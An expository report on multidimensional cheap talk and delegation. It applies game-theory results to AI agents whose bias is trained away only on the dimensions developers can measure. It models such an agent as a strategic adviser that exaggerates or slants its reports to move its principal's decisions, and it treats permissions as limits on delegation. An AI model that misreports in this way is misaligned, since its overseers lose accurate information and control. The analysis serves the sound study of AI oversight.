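# Biased advisers and agents corrected on only some dimensions: multidimensional cheap talk and delegation

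## Biased advice and limited discretion when there is one decision

Cheap talk and delegation are two ways for a decision-maker to use the knowledge of someone who is better informed but has different interests. In cheap talk, the informed person gives advice through messages that are free to send, that nobody can check and that bind nobody. In delegation, the informed person makes the decision, usually within limits. Economists have studied both since the late 1970s. Their examples come mostly from organisations and politics, where shareholders restrict the plans a chief executive may carry out, legislators constrain agencies that know more than they do, and payments for good behaviour are often illegal or ineffective.

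The early models contain a single decision. Real advisers and delegates deal with several matters at once and may be biased by a different amount on each. In later models, the outcome depends on how the bias is spread across those matters as well as on its size. This is relevant to artificial intelligence because developers train AI agents against what they can measure, which may remove an agent's bias on the measured matters and leave the rest. People who rely on such an agent still have to judge how far to believe its reports and how much to let it decide. This report covers the one-decision case first because the later results depart from it.

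### The model

The principal bears the outcome of the decision. The agent, which may be a person, a firm or a piece of software, knows something she does not, and either advises her or decides for her. The state, written θ, is what only the agent knows. In an example from a lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare, the state is how close the economy is to a recession, and the decision is how much to cut interest rates. The worse the outlook, the deeper the right cut. Suppose the governor of the central bank decides, and her adviser, who has seen the figures, always prefers a somewhat deeper cut than she does.

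The principal considers every state θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. Her ideal decision is θ, and the agent's is θ + b, where the bias b is positive, the same in every state, and known to both. Each party's loss is the squared gap between the decision and its own ideal, so one large mistake is worse than several small ones that add up to it. Unless stated otherwise, "loss" means the principal's expected loss, with no factor of one half. A negative b would mirror the results and leave the losses unchanged.

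The principal's expected loss ranges from 0, when the principal knows θ, to 1/12 (about 0.083), when the principal has no information and chooses the average state, 1/2.

### What a biased adviser can credibly report

If the principal believes the agent's report, the agent gains by reporting θ + b instead of the true state θ, because she will carry out whatever it reports. She can foresee this and subtract b, but an agent that expects this will report θ + 2b, and one that expects her to subtract 2b will report θ + 3b. Whatever fixed discount she applies, the agent's best reply makes it too small by b. Chakraborty and Harbaugh, in *Comparative Cheap Talk*, describe this spiral of exaggeration and discounting and point out that it hurts the agent too. An agent that could commit to telling the truth would lose b² on average, while an agent whose principal ignores it loses b² plus the variance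 of the state.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows how a biased agent can still communicate credibly. The agent divides the range of states into intervals and reports only which interval contains the true state. Such coarse reports can be credible because the agent cannot exaggerate slightly. It must either tell the truth or report a different interval, which may move the decision further than the agent wants. Under standard assumptions, every equilibrium takes this form, where an equilibrium is a way of reporting and a way of responding such that neither party gains by changing its own alone. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, found errors in the proof that such equilibria exist and gave a correct proof of the same theorem.

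Chakraborty and Harbaugh work through the case b = 0.1, in which the agent wants a decision 0.1 above the state. The agent reports "low" when the state is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above. The principal responds with the midpoint of the reported interval, which is 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". An agent that sees a state of exactly 0.3 wants 0.4, which is halfway between those responses, so it is indifferent between the messages. It prefers to say "low" for any lower state and "high" for any higher one. A boundary at 0.5 would not work, because the principal would respond with 0.25 or 0.75, and an agent that saw 0.45 would want 0.55 and so say "high". The boundary has to move down until "high" covers such a wide range of states that an agent just below the boundary no longer prefers the principal's response to it.

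The same indifference condition governs any number of intervals. At each boundary the agent's ideal, which is the boundary plus b, must fall midway between the principal's responses on either side. Each response is the midpoint of its interval, and a line of algebra then gives the rule that every interval is wider than the one below it by 4b. If there are N intervals, their widths add up to 1 only when the lowest has width 1/N − 2(N − 1)b, and this is a positive number only if

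2N(N − 1)b < 1.

The largest whole number N that passes the test is the number of intervals in the most detailed advice the agent can credibly offer. Two intervals are possible only if the bias b is below 1/4, three only if it is below 1/12, and four only if it is below 1/24. If b is 1/4 or more, the only equilibrium is babbling, in which the messages carry no information and the principal chooses 1/2 whatever she hears.

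The loss follows from the widths. When the principal knows only that the state lies in an interval of width w, her expected squared error is w²/12, and the state falls in that interval with probability w. Adding up w³/12 over the intervals gives

loss from asking = 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3.

With N equal intervals, the loss would be 1/(12N²). The bias makes the intervals unequal, which adds the rest of the loss. At b = 0.1, the largest possible N is 2, and the loss is 1/48 + 0.01, or about 0.031, compared with 0.083 with no advice.

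Babbling is an equilibrium for every value of b, since an agent whose principal ignores it has no reason to be informative and a principal whose agent is uninformative has no reason to listen. So are all the partitions coarser than the finest. From here on, the parties are assumed to settle on the finest, as is usual. This convention is well justified here because adding an interval lowers the principal's expected loss exactly when the resulting partition is feasible. The agent's expected loss is always the principal's plus b², an identity due to Sobel and Crawford, so before the agent learns the state both parties would choose the same equilibrium.

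Other forms of communication can do slightly better than a single message. In *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation*, Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009) analysed longer conversations and reports sent through a neutral mediator, who may deliberately add noise before recommending a decision. Noise can help because it weakens the link between what the agent says and what the principal does, which reduces the temptation to exaggerate. Goltsman and colleagues proved that if the principal remains free to ignore the recommendation, no arrangement can bring her loss below b(1 − b)/3. At b = 0.1 this floor is 0.030, barely below the 0.031 from a single message. The mediator matters more when the bias is between 1/4 and 1/2, where a single direct message conveys no information but a noisy mediator can still convey some. At b = 1/4 the floor is 0.0625. When the bias is 1/2 or more, no form of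 communication helps.

### Discretion under a cap

If the principal instead gives the agent complete freedom to decide, the agent chooses θ + b in every state, and the principal's loss is b². At b = 0.1 this is 0.01, about a third of her loss when she asks for advice and decides herself.

She can do better by restricting the set of decisions the agent can choose from, which economists call the delegation set. Since the agent always errs on the high side, the natural restriction is an upper limit. With a cap at c, the agent takes its ideal decision when that is below c and takes c otherwise. A small change in c affects the decision only in states where the cap binds, so the best c is the principal's best guess for those states, which is their average. A cap at 1 − b meets this condition because it binds for states between 1 − 2b and 1, whose average is 1 − b.

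With b = 0.1, the agent may choose anything up to 0.9. It gets its way for states up to 0.8, at a cost to the principal of b² each time, and for states above 0.8 it takes 0.9. That top stretch has width 2b, and within it her squared errors contribute (2b)³/12. The total is

loss under the best cap = b² − 4b³/3,

which at b = 0.1 comes to 0.0087. As the bias grows, the stretch of states in which the cap binds grows twice as fast, and at b = 1/2 it covers the whole range. From there on the best menu contains one decision, 1/2, and the agent has no freedom at all.

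Bengt Holmström pioneered the study of such menus. He and several of his successors assumed that the menu is an unbroken interval, as Koessler and Martimort (2008) note in *Multidimensional communication mechanisms*. Melumad and Shibano (1991), in *Communication in Settings with No Transfers*, showed that, with uniform states and squared losses, the cap is the best menu that involves no chance. Goltsman and colleagues proved that the cap remains best even when the menu can include gambles. An agent with squared losses dislikes gambles, so he would choose high decisions sparingly if they were offered only in that form, but the added scatter always hurts the principal more than the agent's improved behaviour helps her. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, went beyond uniform states and gave conditions under which an interval is the best menu. These conditions hold when the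 two parties' preferences are sufficiently aligned.

Koessler and Martimort, who also have results on two decisions, state the one-decision result with the bias reversed. Their agent wants less than the principal does by an amount δ, so the best menu has a floor at 2δ instead of a cap. The floor binds over a stretch of states of width 2δ, just as the cap binds over a stretch of width 2b. They describe the choice of floor as a trade-off between a fixed rule, which serves the principal's interests but ignores the agent's information, and discretion, which uses that information but serves the agent's interests. The best menu gives full discretion over one part of the range of states and applies a fixed rule over the rest.

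### Asking or delegating

Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, concluded that a principal prefers delegating a decision to asking for advice so long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to her uncertainty. In the model with uniform states, her uncertainty is fixed, so this condition becomes a threshold on b. Whenever advice is informative, the agent can credibly report at least two intervals, so (N² − 1)/3 is at least 1 and the loss from asking exceeds b², the loss from giving the agent complete freedom. Once b reaches 1/4, advice is uninformative and the principal loses 1/12 by deciding alone, so complete freedom remains better until b is about 0.289. Delegation with the best cap remains better until b = 1/2, where it gives the same loss as deciding alone.

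| Bias b | Intervals the agent can report | Loss from asking | Loss from complete freedom | Loss under the best cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.0159 | 0.0025 | 0.0023 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.0308 | 0.0100 | 0.0087 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.0608 | 0.0400 | 0.0293 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.0900 | 0.0540 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.1600 | 0.0747 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.2500 | 0.0833 |

The gap between asking the agent for advice and delegating to it is widest, in relative terms, when the bias b is small, because the loss from asking shrinks roughly in proportion to b, while the loss from delegating shrinks in proportion to b². An adviser with a bias of 0.01 can make at most seven distinct reports, and the principal loses 0.0033 by listening to it, about thirty times what she would lose by letting it decide.

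Dessein also found that keeping a veto typically makes the principal worse off unless the conflict is extreme, and that she sometimes does best to hand the decision to an intermediary. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* contains a case that goes against Dessein's main conclusion. A minister hears a junior official through a senior one, who has the opposite bias and filters the reports. Over some range of misalignment, delegation does worse than this chain of advice. With uniform states and squared losses, this can happen only if the delegation lacks the right cap. Goltsman and colleagues showed that a binding arrangement can reproduce any outcome of non-binding advice, whoever carries the advice, and that the cap is the best binding arrangement.

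The menu is worth having only because it is binding, meaning the principal has committed to letting the agent's choice stand. Suppose the menu runs up to 0.9, b is 0.1, and the agent chooses 0.6. The principal can now infer that the state is 0.5, and she would rather have 0.5. If she overrides the choice, the agent will expect it next time and choose something higher, and the exaggeration that made exact reports worthless will return. Choices at the cap are an exception. When the agent takes 0.9, she learns only that the state is at least 0.8, and 0.9 is what she would pick herself. Asking therefore describes a principal who cannot commit and does what seems best to her after hearing the message, while delegating describes one who can commit to a menu in advance. The later results on several decisions differ sharply depending on whether the principal can commit.

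*Optimal Limited Authority for Principal* (Kolotilin, Li and Li, 2013) studies an arrangement between cheap talk and delegation. The principal can commit only to ruling out some of her own decisions beforehand, and after the agent's report she chooses freely among the rest. In the best equilibrium, the agent again reports one of finitely many intervals. Each decision she has kept is closer to the agent's preference than she would like after hearing the report, which makes the agent reveal more. The arrangement can therefore be better for her than handing the decision over. With uniform states, though, it cannot be better than delegating with the best cap, because the decisions she keeps amount to a menu from which the agent chooses.

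### What a bias is in an AI system

The model ascribes a preference to the agent, and the meaning of this is unclear when the agent is software. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) apply the economics of setting rules for parties with private information to AI agents. Their worked examples use the squared losses and the bias b described above, though the designer may be uncertain of b, which changes the best menu. They give two readings of "AI preferences". Taken literally, the preferences are the rewards on which developers trained the system. They add that these rewards are complicated and that the preferences which emerge from training are often opaque, so nobody can simply read b off the training procedure. The second reading, which economists call revealed preference, treats the phrase as shorthand for coherent behaviour. If a system's choices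 are stable and consistent enough, an observer can represent them as if the system were maximising some function, and b is a number in that description that implies nothing about what, if anything, the system wants.

The as-if reading is enough for the delegation results, which require only that the system, given a menu, picks the option nearest to θ + b. An operator can check this against cases whose true state comes to light later. Bergemann and colleagues give the permissions that users grant to software agents as an example of allowing some actions and forbidding others, and such permissions are in effect a delegation set. The cheap-talk results also assume that the agent's reports respond to what the principal does with them. If a system's estimates are 0.1 too high no matter how anyone uses them, the principal can subtract 0.1 and lose nothing. The interval results apply to a system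 whose reports would rise further once she began subtracting. A record of past overestimates does not distinguish the two kinds of system.

When there are two matters to decide, each is a dimension, the state is a pair (θ1, θ2), and the bias is a vector b = (b1, b2). The loss is the sum of the expected squared gaps on the two dimensions. Partial correction is training that sets the bias to zero on the dimensions the principal can measure and leaves it unchanged on the others. The bias that remains is the residual bias. For example, if an agent has bias vector (0.1, 0.1) and the principal can measure only the first dimension, the residual bias is (0, 0.1). This is an idealisation, since real training may also change the bias on the other dimensions.

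With a single decision, a smaller bias never hurts the principal. As b falls, the loss from asking and the loss under the best cap both fall or stay the same. For example, cutting the bias from 0.4 to 0.3 doesn't change the loss from asking, because she can't believe the adviser in either case. If she treats two dimensions as separate problems, correcting the bias on only one of them never hurts her either. When the agent's biases go from (0.1, 0.1) to (0, 0.1), the loss from asking drops from 0.062 to 0.031, and the loss under the best caps drops from 0.017 to 0.009. But with more than one dimension, she may be able to do better than treating them separately, because what the agent says or chooses on one can discipline what it says or chooses on another.

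## What a biased adviser can credibly say about several matters at once

An adviser that wants every decision to be higher than the principal does has a reason to overstate any single fact. When it knows two facts, it can also make statements that raise her estimate of one and lower her estimate of the other, such as "the first problem is more serious than the second". Whether she can believe such a statement depends mainly on how the bias is split between the two decisions, and in some cases the size of the bias does not matter.

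### The length and direction of a bias

The length of the bias vector b = (b1, b2), written |b|, is √(b1² + b2²), the distance between the agent's ideal pair of decisions and the principal's. Its direction is the proportion in which the bias falls on the two matters. For example, (0.1, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.4) have the same direction but different lengths, while (0.3, 0.4) and (0.5, 0) both have length 0.5 but different directions.

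Suppose the principal takes the decisions a1 and a2 when the states are θ1 and θ2. Multiplying out the agent's squared gaps gives

agent's loss = principal's loss − 2[b1(a1 − θ1) + b2(a2 − θ2)] + |b|².

The last term is the same whatever she decides, so the parties disagree only because of the term in square brackets. That term depends on her decisions only through b1a1 + b2a2, the total of the decisions weighted by the biases. If two pairs of decisions have the same weighted total, the agent and the principal rank them in the same order in every state.

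Moving between two such pairs means moving at right angles to b. This direction is the dimension of agreement, an idea that Battaglini (2002) made central to the subject in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*. With biases (0.1, 0.1), moving in this direction raises one decision and lowers the other by the same amount. With biases (0.3, 0.4), it raises the first decision by 0.4 for every 0.3 taken off the second. The agent's indifference curves, which join decisions it likes equally well, are circles around its ideal, θ + b. At the principal's ideal, θ, the circle through that point runs at right angles to b, whatever the length of b. Battaglini therefore concluded that the transmission of information depends on the direction of advisers' indifference curves at the principal's ideal, not on how close the parties' ideals are.

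### Two advisers, and then one

Battaglini used this geometry to show that two biased advisers can together reveal everything. If one adviser's bias falls entirely on the first decision and the other's entirely on the second, the principal can ask the first adviser about θ2 and the second about θ1, and believe both. Each answer affects only the decision on which that adviser agrees with her, so each does best to tell the truth if it expects the other to do so. The method also works when a bias falls partly on each decision. Each adviser then reports where the state lies along its own dimension of agreement with the principal, and the two reports together determine the state.

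Battaglini proved that full revelation is generically possible with more than one adviser, however large the conflict of interest. The working-paper version of *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* shows that, with squared losses and simultaneous reports, it is sufficient for the advisers' ideal points to be linearly independent. With two advisers and two matters, this condition excludes biases that lie along the same line, because both advisers would then report the same coordinate. Levy and Razin, in *Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, add that the result depends on both advisers knowing exactly the same facts. The result also requires an unbounded set of states. If the states lie in a limited range, a false report from one adviser and a true one from the other can together imply an impossible state, and the principal cannot tell who lied.

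With a single adviser, the principal hears where the state lies along the dimension of agreement and has to estimate the second coordinate herself. If her estimate of the weighted total b1θ1 + b2θ2 changes with the report, the adviser will choose the report that moves it furthest in the adviser's favour.

For example, suppose the biases are equal, θ1 is uniform between 0 and 1, and θ2 is independent and uniform between 0 and 2. The agent reports the difference θ2 − θ1. If it reports 0, the principal expects the two states to add up to 1. If it reports 1.5, she knows that θ1 is at most 0.5 and expects a sum of 2. An agent that wants both decisions higher will therefore exaggerate the difference, even though it and the principal agree on the difference.

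A single agent can reveal its exact position along the dimension of agreement only if the principal's estimate of b1θ1 + b2θ2 is the same for every report. Whether a prior meets this condition depends on the direction of the bias. Levy and Razin proved that when the condition fails, informative advice usually disappears once the bias is large enough.

### Normal states

One prior meets the condition for every direction of bias. Let θ1 and θ2 be independent and normal, each with mean 0 and variance σ². Their joint density depends only on the distance from the centre, so it looks the same from every angle. The principal can then replace the two original coordinates with a new pair:

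u = (b1θ1 + b2θ2)/|b|, which measures the state along b, and

v = (b2θ1 − b1θ2)/|b|, which measures it at right angles to b.

Rotating the axes preserves distances, so the loss is still the sum of the squared errors on u and v. The new coordinates are also independent and normal with variance σ². The agent's ideal is u + |b| on the first and v on the second, so its bias is |b| on the first decision and zero on the second. The agent can therefore reveal v exactly and report u in intervals, as in the one-decision model. Because u and v are independent, revealing v gives the principal no information about u, and neither report affects the other. Levy and Razin show more generally that, for very large biases, the agent can credibly use any number of distinct messages when the coordinates along and across the bias are independent.

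Without advice, the principal's loss is 2σ². Learning v cuts it to σ², however biased the agent is, and a report on u can reduce it further. Take σ = 1 and biases (0.3, 0.4), so |b| = 0.5. The agent can say "low" when u is below about −1.28, which happens a tenth of the time, and "high" otherwise. The principal responds with −1.75 or 0.20. An agent that sees u = −1.28 would ideally want −0.78, which is midway between these responses, so it is indifferent between them and the report is credible. The principal's loss falls to 0.66. Unlike the uniform model, the normal model allows some interval report at any size of bias, because u has no lower end and the boundary can always move further down. As the bias grows, though, "low" becomes so rare that the report barely reduces the loss.

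In this case the principal's loss depends on the bias vector only through its length. An agent with biases (0.5, 0) leaves the principal with the same loss as one with biases (0.3, 0.4), although the principal learns different things from the two.

### Equal biases and uniform states

Let θ1 and θ2 be independent and uniform between 0 and 1, as in the one-decision model, and let the biases be equal, b = (b, b). The weighted total is b times the sum of the two decisions, so the principal can trust any statement from the agent that leaves the principal's estimate of the sum unchanged.

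The simplest credible statement the adviser can make is which state is larger. The larger of two independent uniform states averages 2/3 and the smaller 1/3, so the principal's decisions are (2/3, 1/3) or (1/3, 2/3). Both pairs add up to 1. The advice reduces her total loss from 1/6 (1/12 on each matter) to 1/9.

The agent can go further and reveal the difference d = θ1 − θ2 exactly. Given d, the principal's estimates are (1 + d)/2 and (1 − d)/2 by the symmetry of the square, and they add up to 1 for every d. If the agent reports another difference d′, the sum of the decisions stays at 1 and their difference becomes d′. The agent wants the difference between the decisions to equal θ1 − θ2, because its two equal biases cancel, and a false report raises its loss by (d′ − d)²/2. So it does best to tell the truth, whether b is 0.01 or 100. The principal's remaining error comes from not knowing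 the sum and is the same on both matters, and her loss is 1/12. Levy and Razin describe this equilibrium and show that it exists for every pair of equal biases.

Here the coordinates along and across the bias are dependent, since a large difference between the states leaves little room for the sum to vary. The agent can still report d exactly, because that requires only that the average of the sum stay constant as d varies. But the dependence prevents the agent from adding interval reports about the sum, which it could do with normal states. The intervals would have to vary with d, and the agent loses almost nothing by shading its report of d slightly, so it would do so to get a more favourable estimate of the sum.

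The table compares the principal's total loss on the two matters under several arrangements. In the last column, she lets the agent decide each matter under its own best cap.

| Bias on each matter | Interval reports on each matter | Which state is larger | Exact difference | Best cap on each matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.032 | 0.111 | 0.083 | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | 0.062 | 0.111 | 0.083 | 0.017 |
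| 0.2 | 0.122 | 0.111 | 0.083 | 0.059 |
| 0.3 | 0.167 | 0.111 | 0.083 | 0.108 |
| 0.4 | 0.167 | 0.111 | 0.083 | 0.149 |
| 0.5 or more | 0.167 | 0.111 | 0.083 | 0.167 |

When the bias b is small, the principal learns more by asking about each matter separately, but the exact difference becomes the better report once b passes about 0.144. Once b passes 1/4, reporting the difference also beats delegating the two decisions under separate caps. With one decision, delegation under the best cap was never worse than asking. With two, an adviser too biased to tell the principal anything about either matter alone can still be more useful as an adviser than as a delegate. This comparison limits delegation to separate caps, however. As Chakraborty and Harbaugh point out, a principal who can commit to a menu that links the two decisions can always do at least as well as one who listens to advice.

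### Rankings

The equal-bias example relies on symmetry, and *Comparative Cheap Talk* shows what else follows from symmetry. Chakraborty and Harbaugh keep the usual assumption that the agent's preferences depend on the state. They add a complementarity condition, supermodularity, which requires that the benefit of a higher decision on a matter rise with the state of that matter, for both the agent and the principal. Squared losses satisfy this condition for any bias.

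Suppose the principal will take one high and one low decision, H and L, and the agent chooses which matter gets which. The agent's loss from giving the high decision to the matter with the lower state, compared with the correct assignment, is greater by

2(H − L)(larger state − smaller state).

A biased adviser can sometimes credibly rank matters against each other. Even if it wants two decisions to be much higher than the decision maker does, it still prefers the higher one to go where it is most needed. Chakraborty and Harbaugh proved that a complete ranking is credible however large the bias, if the prior treats all matters alike and each party's own preferences are the same on every matter. Any partial ranking, such as a division of stocks into "buy" and "sell", is also credible under these conditions.

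Rankings become more informative as the number of matters grows, because a place near the top of a long list identifies the state fairly precisely. With N independent uniform states, the principal's loss from a complete ranking is 1/(6(N + 1)) per matter, whatever the bias. With a bias of 0.1 on every matter, a ranking of five matters gives the principal a lower loss than interval reports on each one, and a ranking of nineteen gives a lower loss than delegating each matter under its own best cap.

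The agent itself may prefer to say less. In another of Chakraborty and Harbaugh's examples, a professor advises an employer who hires anyone with expected quality above 3/5. She wants all her students to find jobs. If she ranks three students whose qualities are uniform between 0 and 1, the employer's estimates are 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, and only the best student gets a job. If she names the top two without ordering them, the estimate for each is 5/8, and both get jobs. Chakraborty and Harbaugh suggest that this may explain why some elite schools inflate grades or withhold transcripts.

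Unequal biases weaken rankings, but with two uniform states and squared losses, some version of the ranking survives whenever the biases differ by less than 1/2. The agent then reports whether θ2 exceeds θ1 by more than a fixed margin, which compensates for its greater bias on the first matter. Larger differences may call for a tilted comparison, which weights the two states differently. With a bias of 1 on the first matter and 1/4 on the second, the agent can credibly say whether θ2 is above or below 0.16 + 0.11θ1. The principal then estimates the second state at 0.61 and the first at 0.49 if the report is "above", or 0.11 and 0.54 if it is "below". A bias of 1/4 is just large enough to prevent credible communication about the second matter alone, so adding a matter on which the agent is far more biased makes it more informative about the second. This works because the agent's extreme bias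 on the first matter makes it so sensitive to the principal's estimate there that a small change in that estimate can offset a large change in the other.

As the agent's bias grows, smaller differences in the weights it puts on the two matters can prevent informative advice. When the bias is 1/2 on both matters, Chakraborty and Harbaugh find an informative equilibrium as long as one weight is less than three times the other. At a bias of 1, the limit falls to five thirds.

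### Turning the dividing line

An agent with a very large bias hardly cares about the state. In the formula for its loss, the bracketed term grows with the bias while the principal's loss does not, so the agent judges decisions almost entirely by their weighted total, which does not involve the state. *Persuasion by Cheap Talk* (Chakraborty and Harbaugh, 2010) starts from this extreme. Its agent has transparent motives, meaning that the agent's preferences over decisions do not depend on the state and the principal knows them, as with a salesperson who wants a sale regardless of the product's quality. Such an agent can say nothing credible about a single matter if it always wants a higher decision. With two or more matters, it can always convey something, even when its preferences and the prior are very lopsided.

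They illustrate the proof with a news network that knows how serious two political scandals are. Each scandal's seriousness is independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The audience's estimates are a1 and a2, and the network wants both to be high because scandals bring viewers. If it values both estimates equally, its payoff is a1 + a2, and it can truthfully say which scandal is worse, as in the equal-bias example.

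A partisan network has the payoff 4a1 + a2. If viewers believed its ranking, playing up the first scandal would give it 4 × 2/3 + 1/3 = 3, and playing up the second would give it 2. It would always play up the first, so viewers would learn nothing. The ranking divides the square of possible states along its diagonal, but a different dividing line will make the network's report credible.

To find it, we can draw a line through the centre of the square and label its two sides A and B. The network says which side contains the truth, and the audience's estimates are the averages of the states on that side. If the line is the diagonal and A is the side where the first scandal is worse, the network's payoff is 1 higher from saying "A" than from saying "B". Turning the line through half a circle returns it to the diagonal with the labels swapped, so the difference becomes −1. The estimates change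 smoothly as the line turns, so at some angle in between the difference is zero and the network gains nothing by lying.

For the partisan network, the line is θ2 = 0.5 + 0.36(θ1 − 0.5), much flatter than the diagonal. If the network plays up the first scandal, the estimates are about (0.56, 0.26). If it plays up the second, they are (0.44, 0.74). Its payoff is 2.5 in both cases, because playing up the first scandal, which it favours, raises the audience's estimate of that scandal only slightly and greatly lowers its estimate of the other. The audience's loss is 0.106, a little lower than the 0.111 from the even-handed network's ranking. So the slant does not make this two-way report less accurate overall, but the audience now learns mostly about the second scandal. If the network cared only about the first, the line would be flat, and the audience would learn only whether the second scandal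 was above or below average.

The argument relies on the Borsuk–Ulam theorem, a result in topology, so it works for any number of matters. In slides on the paper, Chakraborty and Harbaugh explain the theorem with temperatures. Suppose Nashville is ten degrees warmer than the opposite point on the globe, in the Indian Ocean near Perth. On the way from Nashville to that point, the difference between each place and its opposite goes from plus ten to minus ten, so somewhere it must be zero. The dividing line can turn about any interior point of the set of states. With a suitable choice of that point, each of the two messages has a probability of at least 1/(N + 1) when there are N matters.

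Credible messages are also possible when the agent wants one estimate high and the other low. In another of their examples, a political campaign wants voters to think well of its own candidate and badly of the rival. If its payoff is 4a1 − a2, where a1 and a2 are voters' estimates of its own candidate and the rival, the possible estimates are (0.56, 0.74) and (0.44, 0.26). Praise for its own candidate is credible because it also raises voters' estimate of the rival, and an attack on the rival is credible because it also lowers their estimate of its own candidate.

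*Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* (Lipnowski and Ravid, 2020) shows a more general way for an agent to gain credibility, which is to make its self-serving messages less informative. In the paper's leading example, a think tank gets a payoff of 2 if a lawmaker passes reform 2, 1 if she passes reform 1, and 0 if she keeps the status quo. One reform is good and the other bad, with equal chances, and the lawmaker will pass a reform only if she is at least three quarters sure that it is the good one. If she believed every recommendation, the think tank would always recommend reform 2. Suppose instead that it recommends reform 2 whenever that reform is good and also one third of the time when it is bad. The recommendation then leaves the lawmaker exactly three quarters sure that reform 2 is good, so she is indifferent about passing it. If she passes it half the time, the think tank's expected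 payoff is 1, the same as from recommending reform 1, so it has no reason to deviate. The flat dividing line gives the partisan network credibility in a similar way, by making news about its favourite scandal nearly uninformative about that scandal.

### More detail along every dimension but one

An agent whose payoff is a weighted total of the estimates, as the news network's is, can refine the two-message report. Its indifference curves are straight lines, and the audience's original estimates lie on the same line as the two possible new ones because they are an average of them. The network can therefore repeat the procedure inside each half. Within side A, it draws a second line through an interior point and turns it until the two new estimates give it equal payoffs. Those estimates average to the old estimate for side A, so they also lie on the original indifference line. After k rounds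 there are 2^k messages, and the network is indifferent among all of them.

If each line goes through a suitably central point, no message has a probability above (2/3)^k, which shrinks towards zero as k grows. The estimates can then be as close together as one likes along the whole indifference line. Chakraborty and Harbaugh extended this to N matters and proved that an agent with linear preferences can reveal almost all information on N − 1 dimensions, for any prior with positive density everywhere and any set of weights. On the remaining dimension, the agent wants more whatever the truth. An agent with transparent motives that advises on ten matters can therefore give detailed information about nine combinations of them.

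When the agent's indifference curves are not straight, the estimates from later rounds may not all give the agent the same payoff. If the agent prefers extreme estimates to averaged ones, it can equalize the payoffs by deliberately making the more attractive messages less precise. Chakraborty and Harbaugh show that arbitrarily many messages are still possible in this case.

The shape of the curves also determines whether the agent gains by talking. An agent with linear preferences gains nothing, because every credible message leaves it on the indifference line where it started. A seller who wants to sell either of two products does gain. Suppose the quality of each product and the value the buyer places on walking away are all uniform between 0 and 1. Without advice, the buyer expects a quality of 1/2 from either product and buys half the time. If the seller says which is better, the buyer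 expects 2/3 from that one and buys two thirds of the time, and both are better off.

### How much the principal must know about the agent

These results require the principal to know the agent's motives, and a principal who misjudges them can do worse than with no advice. Suppose viewers wrongly think the partisan network is even-handed and believe its ranking. It always says that the first scandal is worse, so their estimates are always (2/3, 1/3) and their loss is 2/9, compared with 1/6 if they had ignored it. If they believe its exact report of the difference, it says that the first scandal is worse by the largest possible amount. Their estimates are then (1, 0) and their loss is 2/3, four times the loss with no advice. An agent whose motives are misjudged can do more harm when the principal accepts more detailed reports.

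An agent whose preferences depend on the state does less harm, because it does not want the decisions to stray too far from the state. Suppose the principal wrongly believes that the agent's two biases, b1 and b2, are equal. She lets it report the exact difference between two uniformly distributed states and believes the report. With squared losses, the agent overstates the difference by b1 − b2, or by less near the edge of the possible range. This adds at most (b1 − b2)²/2 to her loss. If the biases are 0.5 and 0.4, it adds at most 0.005 to a loss of 0.083.

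Chakraborty and Harbaugh give three results on how far their conclusions hold when the agent's motives are not fully transparent. In the first, the principal knows that the agent is one of a few types. For example, a car magazine may favour one of several manufacturers, and its readers may not know which. If there are more matters than types, some two-message report is credible for all the types at once. With N matters, the boundary between the two messages can be rotated in N − 1 independent ways, and making each type indifferent between the messages removes one of these degrees of freedom. With two matters and two types, such a report is no longer guaranteed to exist.

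Chakraborty and Harbaugh's second result concerns an agent who advises on two matters and is very likely to be of one type. Under mild conditions, an informative equilibrium still exists. The likely type reports honestly, while the unlikely types always send whichever message gets the response they prefer from the principal, who allows for this. Chakraborty and Harbaugh connect the result with DellaVigna and Kaplan's finding that Fox News had a large influence on voting in places where few viewers expected it to be conservative.

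The third result concerns an agent that cares about the state but has a very large bias. If the biases grow in fixed proportion, and the agent's loss is its distance from its ideal, its preferences approach those of an agent with transparent motives. Its gain from lying in any of the equilibria described above shrinks towards zero, so a tiny cost of lying would keep it honest. The 2007 results included no such cost, which is why tolerance for unequal weights narrowed there as the bias grew. Without the cost, an agent with a large bias is almost indifferent between two estimates with the same weighted total, but its slight preference depends on which is nearer the state. With equal weights, its choice divides the states along a line parallel to b, and the principal's averages on the two sides of that line usually have different weighted totals. An agent with fully transparent motives accepts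 any dividing line, so the line can turn until the totals match.

The third result also depends on how the agent's loss is measured. With squared losses, the agent's gain from choosing the nearer of two estimates with equal weighted totals does not shrink as the bias grows, and Chakraborty and Harbaugh note that the penalty for lying would then have to rise in proportion to the bias. The equal-bias example with uniform states doesn't require such a penalty, because the agent there strictly prefers telling the truth. It does require the direction of the bias to stay fixed, and training that removed the bias on one matter would both shorten the bias vector and change its direction.

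## Advice before and after bias is removed on one dimension

Suppose an agent advises on the budgets of two projects and wants both to be higher than the principal does. Its developers can check its past estimates for the first project but not for the second, so they train away its bias on the first. The advice on the first project then gets better, but the advice on the second can get worse, in some cases by as much as the advice on the first improves.

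*Signaling Games in Multiple Dimensions* (Kazıklı, Gezici and Yüksel, 2021) describes the agent's advice before the correction, when the agent has equal biases on two matters. *Quadratic Multi-Dimensional Signaling Games and Affine Equilibria* (Sarıtaş, Yüksel and Gezici, 2015) describes the advice after it, when the agent is biased on only one. The comparison between the two situations and the calculations that follow from it are arithmetic on these models, not published theorems. They assume that the states are independent, that the principal knows the agent's biases before and after the correction, and that the correction leaves the second bias unchanged.

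### Equal biases, with one removed

Let θ1 and θ2 be uniform between 0 and 1, and let the agent's biases be (b, b), with b at least 1/4. As the previous section showed, the agent can reveal the difference θ1 − θ2 exactly. The principal is left with a loss of 1/24 on each matter, or 1/12 in total.

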